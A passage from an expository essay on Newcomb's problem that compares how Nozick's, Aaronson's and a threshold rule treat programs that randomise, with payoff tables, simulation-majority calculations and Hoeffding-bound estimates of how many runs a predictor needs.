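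Neal notes that under Aaronson's rule, as in the original problem, EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. CDT's recommendation applies to a program that is already running. For a programmer who submits the code before the prediction is made, CDT recommends p = 1, as EDT does.

Aryal and colleagues tested their learning agent on a version of Newcomb's problem that uses Aaronson's rule when the predictor is perfect. With a less accurate predictor, the probability that the box is full is still a straight-line function of p, and so is the expected payoff. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so randomising can't beat both p = 0 and p = 1.

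*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) has a version in which the payoff isn't a straight line. With p as the probability of the first of two actions, the expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4

This still rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. The paper uses it to criticise regret, which compares what an agent earned with what other actions would have earned. To minimise regret here, an agent would have to choose the policy with the lowest actual reward, just to reduce the value of actions it doesn't take.

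Randomising does earn more under a threshold rule, which treats a program as a one-boxer if p, its probability of one-boxing, is above one half. (Neal mentions a version in which either prediction counts as correct at exactly one half.) The box is then certain to be full, so the expected payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − p), and the program's author should make p as small as possible while keeping it above one half. There is no best value, since some number is always closer to one half. But if the program uses ten random bits, p must be a multiple of 1/1,024. The best choice is then 513/1,024, which earns an expected $1,000,499.02.

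| Probability of one-boxing | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Threshold at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.25 | $750 | $250,750 | $750 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.75 | $250 | $750,250 | $1,000,250 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The threshold rule is the most accurate for any given program, because Omega always predicts the more likely act. At p = 0.9, Omega is right 90% of the time, compared with 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% under Aaronson's rule. But under the threshold rule, authors who want the most money will submit programs with p just above one half, and Omega will be right only slightly more than half the time. Under Aaronson's rule, they will submit programs that always one-box, and Omega will always be right.

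Even under the threshold rule, randomising gains less than $500. An author who isn't sure which rule Omega uses should hardly ever try it. Suppose Omega uses either the threshold rule or Aaronson's. Choosing p = 0.51 instead of p = 1 gains $490 under the threshold rule and loses $489,510 under Aaronson's, so the author would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the threshold rule to expect a gain from randomising.

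Randomising is much more useful in Death in Damascus, where a person chooses between two cities and wants Death to predict the wrong one. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives the person a fair coin that Death can't predict, and EDT then recommends tossing it. In Newcomb's problem, the program's author wants Omega to predict one-boxing, and unpredictability helps only with the last $1,000.

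### One simulation, three or a thousand

Omega can follow Aaronson's rule without choosing it explicitly or knowing p. It runs the program once, with fresh random bits, and fills the box if the program one-boxes, which happens with probability p.

Neal considers an Omega that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. This would be pointless for a deterministic program, since all three would agree. For a randomised program, two or three of the simulations one-box with probability

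q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The expected payoff is 1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p). To find the best p, set the derivative to zero:

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

so p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. This has two solutions, and the one that maximises the payoff is p = 0.99983. The program then gets an average of about 17 cents from the transparent box. It gives up about 8 cents through the small chance that two simulations both take two boxes. The net gain over $1,000,000 is eight cents.

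Neal shows that a chooser reaches the same p without knowing whether it is the original or a simulation. He assumes that it is equally likely to be any of the four, wants the original to get the money, and expects the others to use the same p. If it is the original, one-boxing loses $1,000. If it is a simulation, its choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and one-boxing then gains $1,000,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

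−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, the same condition as before. If p were slightly higher than 0.99983, the other two simulations would disagree too rarely and two-boxing would look better, so the chooser would lower p. If p were slightly lower, the chooser would raise it. EDT and CDT agree here because the chooser already knows p, so the act it draws is no further evidence about what the others do.

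Below the solution near zero, p = 0.00017, the other two simulations again rarely disagree, because both almost always take both boxes. Two-boxing looks better, so the chooser lowers p until it reaches 0. A program that starts out expecting its other runs to take both boxes can therefore settle on two-boxing and receive $1,000. An author who compares values of p before the prediction avoids this by choosing p = 0.99983.

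Neal thinks the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that the original and its simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. They can make different choices when their random bits differ, but they still share the same p, which FDT can treat as the output of a single function. So the example counts against the claim that all the runs must act alike, but not against the claim that they all carry out one policy.

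The calculation extends to any odd number of simulations, n = 2m + 1. One simulation's choice is decisive when the other 2m split evenly. If C(2m, m) is the number of ways to pick m simulations out of 2m, this has probability C(2m, m) × (p(1 − p))^m. Raising p slightly changes the majority's probability of one-boxing at n times this rate, so the best p satisfies

n × C(2m, m) × (p(1 − p))^m = 0.001

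A chooser that might be any of the n + 1 runs arrives at the same equation. It has one chance in n + 1 of being the original and n chances in n + 1 of being a simulation, and the n + 1 cancels. These are the solutions above one half, with p = 1 for a single simulation:

| Simulations | Best probability of one-boxing | Expected gain over $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
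| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |

As n grows, the majority becomes a more reliable sign of whether p is above one half, and the gain approaches the threshold rule's limit of $500. Running more simulations doesn't make Omega more accurate if authors know how many it runs. Omega is always right when it runs one, because authors then submit programs that always one-box, but it is right only about 57% of the time when it runs 1,001.

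### Estimating the probability or reading it

In Aaronson's lecture, a student suggested working out the probabilities of someone's choices by running a simulation many times. Aaronson replied that the interesting case is one where, as in real life, nobody can repeat the trial. If the chooser is a program, Omega can repeat the trial by running the program with new random bits each time.

How many runs it needs depends on how close p is to one half. By Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, the share of one-boxing in N independent runs falls short of p by ε or more with probability at most

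e^(−2Nε²)

Suppose p is 0.51 and Omega goes by the majority. Omega makes a mistake only if the share falls at least 0.01 below p. Setting e^(−2N × 0.0001) to 0.01 gives N = 23,026, so about 23,000 runs are enough to keep the chance of error to at most 1%. If Omega must also recognise a program whose p is exactly one half, it can place the dividing line at 0.505. This halves ε, so keeping the chance of each error to at most 1% takes four times as many runs, about 92,000.

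The bound is conservative, and a more exact calculation gives about 13,500 runs in the first case. In either calculation, if p is ten times closer to one half, Omega needs about a hundred times as many runs. If each run takes 17 minutes, 23,000 runs take nearly nine months on one machine. But Omega can use many machines at once. If the program draws its random bits only at the end, Omega can also run the long part before the draw once and repeat only the rest.

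An author facing this Omega should choose a p slightly higher than 0.51, because a 1% chance of an empty box costs $10,000 on average and the author is trying to gain only $490. By the equation for n simulations, the best p against 23,000 runs is about 0.516, with an expected gain of $483.

Omega can often get p much more cheaply from the code:

```
r = ten random bits, read as a number from 0 to 1,023
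if r is less than 513:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
```

Omega can see at once that p is 513/1,024. By Hoeffding's bound, it could take 2.4 million random trials to determine whether p is above or below one half with a 1% chance of error. Omega could also calculate p exactly by running the program once on each of the 1,024 possible bit strings and counting the results.

A hundred random bits can form about 10^30 strings, too many to check one by one. If the program uses the bits in a complicated way, nobody knows a fast general method for finding p, the share of strings that lead to one-boxing. Omega then has to estimate p, and the program's author can choose a p too close to one half for Omega to classify the program reliably.

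Nozick's rule is even harder to apply by running the program, because Omega must know whether p, the probability of one-boxing, is exactly 1. A program with p = 0.999999 would one-box in all of 23,000 runs about 98% of the time, so Omega has to establish from the code that no string of bits leads to two-boxing. Omega can apply Aaronson's rule by running the program once.

### When a program knows its own probability

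Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem include two requirements on Omega's accuracy. First, an outside observer must find Omega right equally often about choosers who take one box and choosers who take both. Second, the probability the chooser assigns to Omega being right, given the act, must not depend on anything else the chooser knows. For a chooser who randomises, the first requirement can hold while the second fails.

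In his example, half of the choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Omega can tell the two groups apart perfectly and predicts the more likely act for each. Out of 1,000 choosers, the results would on average be:

| Choosers | Omega predicts | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with p = 0.8 | one-boxing | 400 | 100 |
| 500 with p = 0.2 | two-boxing | 100 | 400 |

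Omega correctly predicts the choices of 400 of the 500 people who take one box and 400 of the 500 who take both. An observer would record an accuracy of 0.8 for each act. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000 by EDT's usual calculation.

But suppose a chooser knows that its own p is 0.8 and how Omega works. It can deduce that Omega predicted one-boxing and filled the box. Omega was then certainly right if the chooser takes one box and certainly wrong if it takes both, so neither probability is 0.8. EDT now compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and recommends taking both boxes. A chooser that knows its p is 0.2 can deduce that the box is empty, and should also take both.

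Neal suggests a weaker condition for such cases, which is that nothing the chooser knows may change the probability that Omega is right before the act is settled. The chooser with p = 0.8 satisfies this, because Omega is right with probability

1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8

The figure is the same for the chooser with p = 0.2. Under the weaker condition, Omega's overall accuracy is unchanged, but EDT's usual argument for one-boxing is no longer supported, because it depends on the act being evidence about what the box contains.

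Suppose a program sets p to 0.8, draws its bits, and then applies EDT to the act before answering. Once the program knows p and Omega's rule, the bits give it no further information about the box, so it always takes both boxes. Its actual probability of taking one box is therefore 0, and Omega leaves the box empty. A program that obeys its bits without recalculating keeps its expected $1,000,200. When Neal says that EDT recommends p = 1 under Aaronson's rule, he is applying EDT to the choice of p.

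### Is Nozick's restriction justified?

Nozick's restriction covers people who consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin or going by the colour of the next object they see. Neal calls it unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that Omega leaves the box empty if the chooser's reasoning involves logarithms, and notes that people commonly use random strategies in games. Arbital's entry similarly objects that leaving the box empty for coin-flippers violates "algorithm-independence", the principle that the payoff should depend on what a chooser does and not on the method used to choose it.

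For programs, that objection depends on what counts as randomising. The toy program with seed 7 uses a random-looking method, but its choice is certain. If a different seed made it one-box, and Omega still left the box empty because the code contained a generator, Omega would be judging the method. The same would be true if Omega left the box empty for a program that tosses a physical coin to decide which argument to examine first and then one-boxes either way. But if Omega's rule applies only when p is strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff depends on the program's policy, and two programs with the same p are treated the same however they are written. Arbital's objection doesn't apply to this version of the rule, but Neal's complaint that nobody has given a reason for it still does.

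One possible reason for Nozick's rule is that Omega can't reliably predict random choices. If a program decides by flipping a fair coin, Omega can be right only half the time, but Omega is supposed to be seldom wrong. Nozick's rule avoids this conflict by making randomisation unprofitable. Aaronson's rule does the same without treating randomisers as a special case, so Nozick's restriction isn't needed for this purpose. Neal adds that choosers in the standard problem usually have no reason to randomise. Someone who finds the two acts equally good can simply pick one.

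*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* notes that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, but says it is odd for a theory of learning to depend on this ability. It seems just as odd for advice about Newcomb's problem to depend on it. Under Aaronson's rule, the best program always takes one box, whether or not the computer has a source of random bits.

Nozick's rule also has a practical problem if Omega applies it literally. Real hardware occasionally makes errors, so even the program `return "one box"` has a tiny chance of doing something else. Its p is not exactly 1, and Omega would have to leave the box empty for every program. To avoid this, Omega could fill the box whenever p is at least 0.99. The author's best p would then be 0.99, with an expected payoff of $1,000,010.
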